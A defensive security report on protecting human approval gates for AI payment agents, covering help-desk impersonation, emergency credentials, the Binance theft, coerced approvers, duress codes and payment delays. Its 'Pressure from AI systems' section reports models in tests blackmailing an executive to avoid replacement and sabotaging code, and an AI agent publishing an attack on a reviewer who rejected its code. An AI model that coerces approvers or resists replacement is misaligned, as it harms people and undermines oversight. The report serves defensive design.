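In spring 2025, criminals attacked several British retailers, including Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks & Spencer, told a parliamentary committee that July that the intruders first got in on April 17 through impersonation, and that a third party was involved. He said they had posed as a particular person, using that person's details, rather than simply asking someone to change a password. The company expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. In response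 to the attacks, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to review how their help desks verify staff before resetting passwords, especially for staff with extensive powers. Norman gave few details of the impersonation, and the attackers are not known to have interacted with an approval gate.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its help-desk contractor Cognizant in July 2025 over a 2023 break-in. Clorox alleges that a caller posing as an employee persuaded the contractor's staff to reset the employee's password and additional login factors without verifying who was calling. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage its security.

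A passkey's resistance to phishing makes no difference if a caller can have the passkey replaced. Asking the caller for a job title or a manager's name doesn't help much, because thieves collect such details in advance, as the Drift thief did.

The best control is a spare key, registered at the same meeting as the main one and kept in a safe. A director who loses the main key can use the spare to cancel the lost key and register a new one, so nobody has to verify a caller's identity. The help desk then needs no power to replace approvers' keys, and without that power it can't be tricked into replacing one for a thief.

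If the director loses both keys, the company should repeat the original identity proofing in person and get the other two approvers' consent. The waiting period and the notice apply again. Meanwhile, the other two approvers can still form a 2-of-3 quorum. The company also needs a plan for a fire that destroys several people's keys at once. It could store one spare per approver outside the office, with different custodians, so that no custodian holds a quorum.

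Reporting a loss should be much easier than replacing a key. If the director phones from an airport to report a stolen key, the help desk should suspend it at once, even without proof of identity. An impostor who makes that call can block an approver but can't approve anything. Two false reports against different approvers would stall a 2-of-3 quorum, which is inconvenient but less harmful than a fraudulent payment.

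### Falling back to a weaker login

Many login pages have a link such as "Try another way", which may let the user sign in with a password and a texted code, a single-use backup code from a printed list, or an emailed link. Whoever uses one of these fallbacks usually gets the same session as someone who used a passkey. The relay page described earlier exploits this by showing the director a message that the security key isn't working.

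The company doesn't have to remove these methods, because a director with a dead phone may still need to see what is waiting. But a fallback login should only let someone read and refuse requests. It shouldn't let them approve a payment or register a key, because a texted code would then be enough to authorize a payment. If the company keeps a spare key in the safe, this restriction is unlikely to lock it out.

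Fallbacks can be easy to miss because they are often part of other software. The gate may require a passkey while the login server lets anyone with access to the director's mailbox reset the account and register a new passkey. An operator can look for these fallbacks by giving a tester the director's password, mailbox and phone number, but no key, and asking them to get a small payment approved.

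### Emergency access

If the login server fails on payday, nobody can approve anything. For such emergencies, many organizations keep a separate set of credentials that works without the normal checks. Administrators call this break-glass access, after the glass panel over a fire alarm.

An attacker can steal these credentials, or create an apparent emergency so that someone uses them. An employee in a hurry may also use them to avoid a slow approval. Because the credentials have to work when other systems are down, they may be exempt from the checks that protect ordinary logins.

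To guard against this, the company can divide the credentials between two people, so that neither can use them alone. It can also limit what the credentials allow. In the example, they might allow payments of salaries and payments to existing suppliers at accounts already on file, but not adding a supplier or changing a rule, so a thief with both halves still couldn't send $500,000 to a new account. Any use should alert all the approvers, and the access should expire within an hour or so. The company should then replace the credentials and review their use the next day. The agent should have no access to the credentials.

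### Changing the rules

An administrator can usually edit the list of approvers, the number required and the amount above which a payment needs approval. If one person can make these changes alone, the 2-of-3 quorum protects no better than a single approver. A thief with the administrator's account could raise the approval threshold from $10,000 to $1 million, let the agent pay the false invoice, and restore the threshold a minute later.

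A rule change should therefore need at least as many approvals as the most dangerous action it could unlock:

```
quorum(change) ≥ the largest quorum(action),
    over every action the change could make easier
```

If payments need two approvals and deleting the customer database needs three, changing a list of approvers shared by both needs three. It also matters who approves the change, so three developers who can't release a payment shouldn't be able to change who approves payments.

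Replacing a key also counts as a rule change, because it changes whose signature the gate will accept. If any two approvers could consent to a replacement under a 3-of-5 rule, two corrupt approvers could replace an honest colleague's key with one of their own and have the three signatures they need. Replacing a key should therefore require consent from three of the other four approvers.

Some changes unlock an action only indirectly. A company might let an office manager name deputies for approvers who are on leave. If the office manager can also record who is on leave, that manager can mark the director and the treasurer as absent, name two friends as deputies, and have the $500,000 approved. An operator therefore has to trace each permission to the payments it could eventually release.

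The gate can handle a rule change much like a payment. It shows the old and new rules side by side, each approver signs the exact change, and everyone is notified and given a waiting period before it takes effect. A change that tightens a rule can take effect sooner, but removing an approver shouldn't count as tightening, because it may leave two corrupt approvers in charge.

A developer with access to the database might still edit the rules there without using the gate. To prevent this, the payment service can accept only a signed rule file. The approvers sign each new version under the rules in the previous one, and the service rejects any edited file that lacks the necessary signatures. The approvers should create the first version together, when they register their first keys. The protection fails if the developer can also replace the software that checks the signatures.

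### The Binance theft

The thieves who took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, didn't need an approver's signature. The theft was more than four times as large as the previous record, according to *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026). The thieves used an internal AI tool, but the theft didn't involve an approval gate for AI actions.

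Most of what is known comes from an initial report that Binance (2026) published on November 3. Binance warned that its investigation was continuing and that independent reviewers would examine the findings. By that account, the attackers began preparing in June. An engineer on the wallet team, whom Binance calls Engineer A, searched online for an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials, but the attackers had already learned Engineer A's role and who worked on the same team.

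In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B on a genuine job platform. After two interviews, the second with the supposed chief executive of a fictitious company, Engineer B downloaded a coding assignment to a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

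On October 20 the attackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more computers, Engineer A's and a third wallet engineer's. On Engineer A's computer, they found a token with permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on servers. Binance had replaced this computer only four months earlier. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* notes that the company's report doesn't explain how the attackers used the AI tool.

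Nine days later the thieves logged in to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script against the wallet-signing service (Onchain Diary and Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The service started transfers outside the normal withdrawal process. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet) sent 233.46 million units of the currency XRP to the thieves. The first transfers took almost $400 million in several currencies. An internal alert prompted an investigation, but the thieves then took about $1.4 billion in bitcoin as well, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026).

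The thieves also used the signing service to give their own program lasting power over a Binance wallet. They did this with 50 signed transactions that used EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an account give a program on the blockchain some power to act for it. Suspending withdrawals then couldn't stop the losses, because the program didn't use Binance's withdrawal system. The authorization allowed many later transfers without further signatures. Like a change to the gate's rules, it should have needed stricter approval than any one of those transfers.

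Binance canceled the authorization at 00:10 UTC, about four hours after the first transfer. It had split the wallet's key among several parties, much as a threshold signature does, so nobody held a single key that could cancel the authorization immediately. Staff had to work out a special procedure during the theft.

The split key didn't prevent the theft either. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. If that is right, the thieves didn't need to copy a key because they controlled software that could get transactions signed. At Bybit, three executives saw a request, though it was false. Deutscher reports that the thieves at Binance bypassed the approval workflows, so a better display would not have helped there.

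Some of this account may change. Binance's first statement mentioned one compromised laptop, and four days later the company described several. The value of the loss and the $2.85 billion that Binance reported frozen or intercepted both depend on market prices and further accounting. Binance is keeping some technical details secret and hasn't explained what the signing service checked before it signed. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the company engaged Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains in late November to review its security.

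The FBI said on October 31 that North Korea was responsible, as quoted in Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. North Korea denied it.

The AI tool's part in the theft should be examined more closely when more is known. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) quotes no evidence that looser staff permissions helped the thieves, but it reports co-chief executive Yi He as saying that Binance had loosened some of them during the year's AI push and would now tighten them. An internal AI tool that can reach engineers' computers has much the same power as an administrator, and a company should protect it accordingly.

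Other companies had lost money this way before Binance did. Four months earlier, Deloitte Tohmatsu had described thefts in which attackers left the signing keys alone and altered the surrounding software, so that the normal signing process sent them the money. The paper also cites 2025 figures from the analysis company TRM Labs, which show that attacks on infrastructure such as keys, wallets and privileged access accounted for 76% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks but only 45 of roughly 150 incidents. Bybit alone made up about two thirds of that value, so the percentage reflects how large such thefts can be more than how often they happen.

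### Protecting the signing service

For the invoice agent, the payment service is the signing service, because it holds the credential that the bank accepts. The most important protection is for the payment service to check the approvers' signatures itself. If it acts on a message from a separate approval server, as in the AWS pattern, whoever controls that server can release the $500,000. It should instead receive the payment, the approval record and both signatures, and check them against the signed rule file. An attacker who controlled every other server could then block a payment but couldn't make one.

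An attacker who controls the payment service can remove the check. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that uses keys without releasing them, makes this harder. An ordinary module still signs whatever an authorized program sends, as a security key does on an infected laptop. But some modules can also run small programs. If the program that checks the two approvals runs inside the module, a malicious container outside can't get a signature without both approvals. Replacing that program should require the same quorum as a rule change.

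This works only if the bank requires a signature from the module. If the bank also accepts a password stored on the payment server, the thief can use that instead. In that case, the company should have the bank itself require a second approval for large payments.

Deployments need their own approval, because new software can remove every other check. A deployment token like the one stolen from Engineer A should let someone propose a new version but not run it. Two people who didn't write the software review it and sign its digest, and the servers run a container only if its digest has both signatures. The people who approve deployments shouldn't also approve payments. Kobi Sivilya, head of security at Checkmarx, told SiliconANGLE after the theft that organizations should check whether one machine can reach critical services without a second control.

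Requiring two reviewers slows urgent repairs, and the reviewers may miss a few malicious lines in a large change. The payment service should therefore be small and change rarely. A company can update its invoice agent every day and leave the component that releases the money untouched for months.

The payment service should send its logs immediately to a system that its own administrators can't alter. Deutscher reports that the malware at Binance deleted the attackers' tools and the activity logs, which made the investigation harder. If the hardware module numbers its signatures, an investigator can also spot a missing record. A program on a separate system can continuously check the bank's payments against the approvals. Logs can help someone stop a second transfer sooner, although they don't stop the first.

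Stopping payments should be easier than releasing them. Any single approver should be able to halt the payment service, and the company should rehearse canceling every standing authorization, including those held by the bank or on a blockchain. Deloitte Tohmatsu also recommends automatic suspension when a system detects unusual activity. Transfer limits would reduce the loss before anyone reacts.

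### Routes to the $500,000

The table assumes that two of three approvers must sign with passkeys. Without further controls, the help desk is the weakest point, because a thief needs no technical skill to phone it and can try again with another employee after a refusal. One successful call may be enough if it resets the login of an administrator who can change the rules. Once the company has the controls in the third column, the signing service probably becomes the greatest remaining risk, since one flaw in its software could defeat the quorum.

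| Route | What the thief needs without the control | Control | What the thief needs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers' own keys | Two keys and their PINs | The quorum itself | The same |
| New key | Two enrolment links or open sessions | Proofing in person, a signature from an existing key, a waiting period | Two false identities that nobody notices |
| **Lost key (weakest)** | **One or two convincing phone calls** | A spare key, with no replacement by phone | Deception in person and the consent of two approvers |
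| Fallback login | Two passwords and texted codes | No approvals or new keys after a fallback login | Another route |
| Emergency access | One set of credentials | Two holders, and payments only to accounts on file | Both holders and a false account already on file |
| Rule change | One administrator's account | The quorum of the most dangerous action unlocked | Two approvers, and a waiting period that passes without objection |
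| Signing service | One deployment token | Signature checks inside a hardware module, separate approval of deployments | A flaw in the module's program, or a quorum to replace it |

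## Coerced approvers: duress signals, delays and limits

The controls described so far depend on approvers refusing a fraudulent payment once they recognize it. A coerced approver recognizes the fraud and approves it anyway. If a kidnapper orders the finance director to release the $500,000, the director sees the thief's account number on a trusted display, enters the right PIN and touches the right key. The payment service receives the same flags and the same kind of signature as it would for a voluntary approval.

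Stronger authentication doesn't protect against coercion, because an approver can be forced to use a fingerprint reader. CertiK (2026), a blockchain security company, notes that attackers may use a victim's own device to pass biometric checks. The operator therefore has to limit what one approver can release and leave time for someone else to stop the release. A covert way for the approver to call for help may add some protection.

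### Violence, threats, blackmail and orders from above

An attacker who uses violence is probably in the same room as the director, has taken the director's phone and wants to finish quickly. The director can't safely contact anyone.

The director may be sitting among colleagues while someone holds a family member elsewhere, able to ask for help but afraid to. CertiK expects most people to abandon security rules if they believe a loved one is in immediate danger.

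Blackmail can last for months. A blackmailed director is free to talk, but asking for help may mean revealing the secret. A company can make asking easier by naming a confidential contact outside the director's department and promising that nobody will lose their job for reporting blackmail.

Pressure from a superior may not be a crime. A chief executive might tell the director to approve a payment before lunch and stop asking questions. The executive knows the approval rules, sees the director every day and may decide the director's bonus. An alarm that goes to the executive would be useless. Approvers are better protected if they can refuse without giving a reason and the gate doesn't reveal who refused.

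### Evidence from attacks on cryptocurrency holders

The best evidence on forced approvals concerns attacks on cryptocurrency owners. The industry calls these wrench attacks, after a webcomic whose characters discuss hitting someone with a $5 wrench instead of hacking a computer.

For *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024), Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues collected 146 news articles about 147 incidents between 2014 and 2023, and kept the 105 incidents that involved physical force or a threat of force or harm. They also searched 37 online forums but found only three accounts by victims. Finally, they interviewed ten people, six of whom were victims or directly associated with victims, and heard about 11 attacks.

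In the news reports, attackers got the money or the means of access to it in 70 cases and failed in 29. The other six reports didn't give the outcome. Some attacks failed because the wallet was empty, or because the victim refused or gave false access details. Experience with security didn't protect people. In three cases, attackers broke into cryptocurrency firms and assaulted employees, which is the closest this study comes to an attack on a company's approvers.

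The interviews covered 11 attacks, and victims reported only two of them to the police. Some feared that a report would expose them as cryptocurrency owners, and others doubted that the police would take them seriously. Blackmail and verbal abuse accounted for six incidents in the interviews but only three in the much larger set of news reports. Ten interviews are too few to estimate how many attacks go unreported, but the contrast suggests that news reports miss blackmail in particular. Blackmailers threatened to publish intimate pictures or cause legal trouble, and one pressured the victim through the family.

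### Two counts for the first half of 2026

Chainalysis estimates that attackers stole more than $30 million in violent crypto attacks in the first half of 2026. CertiK counted 52 incidents in the same period and put their value at $124.1 million. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Chainalysis figures.

| | Chainalysis | CertiK |
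|---|---|---|
| Money taken | More than $30 million | No separate figure |
| Total with ransom demands and with blocked or recovered money | $107 million | $124.1 million |
| Incidents in France | 30 | 33 |
| Kidnappings | 52% | 31% |
| Home invasions | 37% | 38% |

The two companies' figures are closer than they appear in headlines, because CertiK's $124.1 million should be compared with Chainalysis's $107 million. Both include money that attackers demanded but never received. In April, for example, kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days and demanded 10 million USDT, a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one dollar per unit. According to CertiK, the family reportedly paid 3 million, and the authorities later recovered 2.46 million. The value of that case is $10 million if one counts the demand, $3 million if one counts the payment, and about $0.5 million if one counts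 the loss after recovery.

The kidnapping figures differ partly because the companies classify attacks differently. If attackers force their way into a house and hold the family there, one company may record a kidnapping and the other a home invasion. Chainalysis says about six of the kidnappings it recorded would change category under the definition other trackers use.

CertiK also reports that the total value was nearly 12 times as high as in the first half of 2025. That increase is weak evidence of a trend because one British case involved about $24 million, almost a fifth of the total. The number of incidents rose by a third, from 39 to 52, and all of that rise came in the first three months.

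Both companies rely on publicly known cases and miss many others. France's interior minister reported 77 incidents in France during the same half-year, more than twice either company's French count. The police figure is probably also too low, since few of Ordekian and colleagues' interviewees went to the police.

Chainalysis reports that victims paid in 67% of attempts in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026. It attributes the decline to a wave of less selective attacks in France, which displaced better-researched ones, so the figures don't show that defences improved. Relatives and acquaintances were the victims in about 25% to 30% of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021, and in more than 40% of the French cases.

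### How far this applies to people who approve AI actions

None of these cases involved an approval gate for an AI system, and the counts can't show how likely an attack on an approver is. The cases do show that attackers target people who control their cryptocurrency themselves. Olejnik explains in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that these owners have no bank in the middle, so an attacker only has to force a transfer. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) adds that nobody can then halt, slow or reverse it.

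A finance director is usually better protected than a cryptocurrency holder, because a second approver may have to agree and the bank may question the payment or try to recall it. Ordekian and colleagues suggest that criminals target cryptocurrency because it is hard to force someone to make a large bank payment. But some actions a coerced approver could let an AI agent take, such as sending out a company's secret designs or erasing its backups, are as irreversible as a bitcoin transfer, and no bank can stop or reverse them. The cryptocurrency cases are therefore most relevant to approvers who can authorize an irreversible action alone.

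Employees also have less reason than owners to resist, because the money isn't theirs, and a company shouldn't want them to risk their lives for it. Pressure from a superior may well be more common at work than violence, but the two companies' counts don't cover it.

Attackers first have to find out whom to threaten. Chainalysis links the French attacks to a tax official who allegedly sold files on wealthy cryptocurrency owners, including their addresses and holdings. A company's list of approvers would help criminals in the same way, so it shouldn't be on the company website or in a directory that every connected application can read.

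### Pressure from AI systems

An AI agent seeking approval could also pressure the approver. Most of the evidence comes from staged tests. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described experiments with 16 AI models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company and could send emails without anyone's approval. It read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair.

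In the main version, which Anthropic ran 100 times per model, the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of the runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and GPT-4o in 15%. When Anthropic removed the goal conflict but kept the planned replacement, the rate fell to 86% for Claude Opus 4 and to about zero for GPT-4.1. With neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement, no model attempted blackmail.

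These percentages don't estimate how often an agent would blackmail a real person. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the scenario to make harmful behavior by two of the Claude models more likely. They also closed off most other ways for the model to reach its goal, for example by having the emails imply that the executive's superiors were unreachable. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

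The experiments are better evidence that an instruction isn't a sufficient safeguard. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still attempted blackmail in 37% of runs. They also asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, but this result makes it harder to dismiss the behavior as play-acting.

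Newer models do better on this test. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly, but that Anthropic still doesn't consider the problem solved. One reason for caution is that newer models still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which they sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

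Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews changes to the widely used charting program matplotlib, has much the same role as an approver. In February 2026, he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. A long personal attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he describes it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent published an apology a day later, according to heise online's *WTF*.

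It isn't certain that the agent acted alone. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, its anonymous operator said he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The case involved public shaming, not a private threat, and there is no sign that the operator set out to make the agent malicious.

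A company can reduce the risk of an agent coercing an approver by limiting what the agent knows and whom it can contact. An invoice agent doesn't need the director's private correspondence, which might contain material for blackmail. When someone refuses a payment, the gate can send the agent the refusal without the person's name. The gate should also hold the agent's messages to outsiders for approval, since otherwise the agent could publish an attack on an approver or write to the approver's family.

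### Duress signals

A duress signal lets an approver secretly report being forced. Some burglar alarms have one. The owner normally turns off the alarm with one code, such as 4821, but if an intruder forces them to turn it off, they can enter a second code, such as 4812, that turns off the alarm and silently alerts the police.

*Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) examines how well this two-password scheme resists an attacker who knows it exists, can see what the victim types, and can demand more than one login.

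Under those assumptions, repeated demands may defeat the scheme. Suppose the gate appears to accept a duress code but withholds the payment. The thief can make the director approve two payments, using a different code for each. One of the codes must be genuine, so one payment goes through. Repetition doesn't help a thief who needs to avoid any alarm, because one of the two codes will trigger it.

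In the other attack, forced randomization, the thief makes the director write down both codes and picks one at random, which gives a 50% chance of choosing the genuine one. Having four duress codes would reduce the chance to 20%, but the director would have to remember five codes.

Clark and Hengartner proposed three alternatives:

| Scheme | How the victim signals duress | Effect of repeated demands |
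|---|---|---|
| 2P-lock | Enters a second password | Two different passwords within a set period lock the account |
| 5-Dictionary | Enters any five dictionary words except the genuine five | The victim can keep inventing new ones |
| 5-Click | Clicks a different permitted spot in at least one of five pictures | The victim can keep choosing other spots |

With 2P-lock, the account stays locked for longer than the attacker can wait. The lock depends only on two different passwords being used, so it doesn't reveal which was genuine. But a thief who knows the director logged in normally a few minutes earlier can infer that any password that locks the account is the duress password. The scheme also fails against someone who can come back later, such as a blackmailer or an employer.

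The 5-Dictionary scheme is meant for these persistent attackers. With a dictionary of 25,000 words, there are about 25,000^5 possible passwords, or 73 bits of security if the user chooses the words at random. A typing error often produces a non-word, which the system rejects without raising an alarm. The scheme also makes forced randomization much less effective, because the director can write down ten sets of words without including the genuine one.

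All these schemes fail if the thief can instead force the director to reveal whatever is needed to reset the password. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner recommend setting and resetting passwords in a controlled place, such as a bank branch. Replacing approvers' keys only in person gives similar protection.

With passkeys, the payment service never receives the PIN, so it can't recognize a duress PIN. An operator who wants a duress signal would have to add a separate code to the approval page.

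The result of a duress approval must also look normal. If a genuine approval pays at once and a duress approval doesn't, the thief can tell them apart by watching the receiving account. If every large payment waits 24 hours, both approvals can produce the same message: "Accepted, payment due tomorrow." A duress signal for payments therefore works best with a delay.

### Whether people would use them correctly

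The objection to duress codes is that people need them when they are least able to remember them. The cryptographer Jon Callas argued in a mailing-list discussion that someone under duress is especially likely to make mistakes with a code they have never practiced. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, agreed and added that many emergency systems expect people to get a complex operation right the first time, under stress. These are plausible expert opinions, not experimental results. The 5-Dictionary scheme also requires more of a frightened person than a burglar alarm does.

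Clark and Hengartner called for user studies. *The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) surveyed 281 people and found that they saw a use for duress passwords in critical institutions and in personal accounts such as banking. The survey is evidence of demand, but it can't show whether people would remember the codes at gunpoint.

Another idea is to detect stress automatically, so that the victim has nothing to remember. Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016), in *Chill-Pass*, played people a minute of music they loved while sensors recorded their brain waves and heart rate. In a preliminary experiment with only five subjects, the system identified people with more than 90% accuracy from 100 samples, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects coercion. The researchers expected the stress of coercion to distort the responses enough to make the login fail. A failed login could be dangerous,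 because the attacker would see it and might blame the victim. The system could also lock out a director who is merely nervous.

False alarms are a problem for any duress signal. Suppose a company's approvers give 3,000 approvals a year and enter the duress code by mistake in one of every 1,000. The company would get three false alarms a year and might never get a real one. Staff would soon expect every alarm to be false. They would still have to respond quietly, since calling an approver to ask "are you being forced?" could endanger a real victim.

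Duress codes are worth adding only if approvers practice them, perhaps twice a year, and the money is safe even when nobody remembers the code.

### Delays and cancellation by someone else

A delay protects the money even if the director does nothing. The gate accepts the approval, notifies the other approvers and waits before executing the payment. Ordekian and colleagues found two cases in which attackers forced a victim to start a transfer through an exchange that held it for 24 hours. The victims used that time to report and stop the transfers.

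Those victims could act before the delay ended, but a captive director can't. Other people must therefore be able to cancel the payment without the director's agreement. CertiK likewise recommends emergency freezes that don't depend on the threatened person alone. The director shouldn't be able to shorten the delay or reverse a colleague's cancellation, because an attacker could force them to do both.

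Colleagues need better evidence than the director's word. If the treasurer phones to ask about the $500,000, a director held at knifepoint may say that everything is fine. The treasurer should instead call the supplier on the number on file and ask for its account number. The supplier isn't under threat and can reveal that the payment is going to a false account.

How long the delay should be depends on how quickly someone notices the attack. If detection is equally likely in every hour, the detection time follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that the delay ends too soon is:

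```
P(delay fails) = e^(-delay / mean detection time)
```

With a mean detection time of 8 hours, a 24-hour delay fails with probability e^(-3), or about 5%. The table shows how strongly this probability depends on the mean detection time.

| Delay | Mean detection time 8 hours | Mean detection time 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 22% | 61% |
| 24 hours | 5% | 37% |
| 48 hours | 0.2% | 14% |

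The formula is too optimistic if attackers choose when to attack. If nobody checks payments between Friday at 6 p.m. and Monday at 9 a.m., an attack on Friday evening has up to 63 hours to succeed, and a 48-hour delay will end before anyone checks. The company should either have someone on duty at weekends or count the delay in working hours. Blackmail also takes longer to notice than a kidnapping, because the director comes to work as usual. To protect against it, a company should require an independent check before releasing a payment and not rely on someone noticing the blackmail.

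### Caps on the loss

A cap limits how much money can leave in a given time, however many valid approvals the gate receives. If the cap is r and someone detects the attack after time T, the loss is at most:

```
loss ≤ r · T
```

If an allowance of $1 million a day builds up steadily and none is left over when the attack begins, a thief who is detected after 36 hours can take at most $1.5 million. If the cap instead resets at midnight, the thief could take $3 million, because a 36-hour attack from 11 p.m. on Monday to 11 a.m. on Wednesday touches three calendar days.

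This cap wouldn't stop the $500,000 payment, which is only half a day's allowance. It would limit the damage from a much larger theft, such as the one from Binance in October 2026, in which the first transfers took minutes. A lower cap for new recipients would also stop the $500,000 payment.

Delays and caps work better together. Let m be the mean detection time and D the delay. If a thief keeps requesting the maximum and the company cancels everything still waiting when it detects the attack, the average loss is:

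```
average loss = r · m · e^(-D/m)
```

At $1 million a day and a mean detection time of 8 hours, the average loss is about $333,000 without a delay and $17,000 with a 24-hour delay. These figures depend on the same optimistic assumption about detection as the table.

### Revocation

Once colleagues suspect coercion, they should suspend the director's key and sessions, along with any standing permission the director has given the agent. Otherwise they may stop one payment while the attacker forces the director to approve another.

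Suspending the key doesn't automatically stop payments that are already waiting, because the director signed them while the key was valid. So the payment service should check each approver's status twice, when the approval arrives and again just before it pays. Approvals can keep their short expiry time, because the service can require the signature to arrive within 15 minutes and then hold the payment for a day.

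Suspension can put the director at risk if the attacker sees an error message. The approval page could keep accepting the director's approvals and showing them as pending, although the service would never execute them. The deception couldn't last beyond the usual delay, but it would give the police some time.

After the money has gone, the company depends on others to recover it. In the Malaysian kidnapping, the authorities recovered 82% of the ransom, which is encouraging but only one case. Nobody can recall secret data that an agent has already sent to a criminal.

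### Urgent actions

Some actions can't wait a day. If an intruder is copying customer records, the agent may need permission to shut down a server immediately. Delays are easiest to justify for actions that are hard to undo, so actions that mainly contain damage, such as blocking an account, can run without delay. They still need approval if they could cause harm themselves, as shutting down a hospital's system would.

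An operator can often split an urgent action into a reversible part and an irreversible part. If a database is leaking data, the agent can disconnect it now and erase it tomorrow. For an urgent purchase, the company can pay a deposit immediately and the rest after the delay.

A few large payments will still be both urgent and irreversible. The company can allow these but require more approvals than usual, from people in different places, and set a separate low cap. It must not rely on the requester to say whether an action is urgent. Otherwise attackers would claim an emergency every time, and an agent under pressure to finish its task might do the same.

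### Captors who wait

An attacker who knows about a 24-hour delay may hold the director until it ends. The Malaysian kidnappers held their victim for four days, so a delay alone won't stop every captor. It may also make the crime worse for the victim by turning an hour-long robbery into a kidnapping.

However, a longer crime is riskier for the attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026) quotes Chainalysis saying that kidnappings take considerable planning and leave attackers exposed for longer. A family or employer may also notice that someone is missing. Delays are probably a stronger deterrent to attackers who want quick money than to organized groups that have already prepared a place to hold someone.

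Captors gain less by waiting if the director's approval is never enough on its own. They then have to hold a second approver as well, or demand a ransom from the company. A ransom demand is still terrible, but the people deciding how to respond are free to talk to the police. The company should choose those people in advance and accept that saving a life may mean paying.

### Whether to announce that nobody can pay alone

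A company could announce that no single employee can release a large payment. Ordekian and colleagues recommend wallets that need several signatures, partly because a victim can then plausibly say they can't transfer the money. That only helps if the attacker believes the victim, so it is better for attackers to know the rule before they choose a target. An attacker who first hears of it from a captive may think the captive is lying.

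The trend in France is a reason for doubt, because attacks became more common there even as fewer of them led to payment, although the attackers may not have known how often others failed. CertiK points out that attacks can be worth the risk even when some fail, if the possible reward is high enough and the organizers hire others to carry them out. If an attack costs the organizers $50,000 and could bring in $500,000, it would bring in $130,000 on average at the 26% success rate that Chainalysis found. A cap that reduced the reward to $100,000 would lower the average to $26,000, less than the attack costs. An announcement may therefore deter more attackers if it mentions the cap as well as the second approver.

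An announcement could also put more people under threat. Attackers who need two approvals may go after two families, and the growing share of relatives among the victims shows that they are willing to target people other than the one who controls the money. Threatening two people at once is harder, and either may manage to alert someone, but the company has still exposed more employees to some risk.

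The most sensible compromise is to publish the rule and keep the approvers' names secret. Secrecy won't stop a superior or a corrupt colleague, who already knows the names, and an outsider may guess that the finance director is one of them. The company should therefore tell approvers about the risk before they accept the role and let them decline. It should also instruct all of them to do what the attacker says in a violent attack and leave others to stop the payment.
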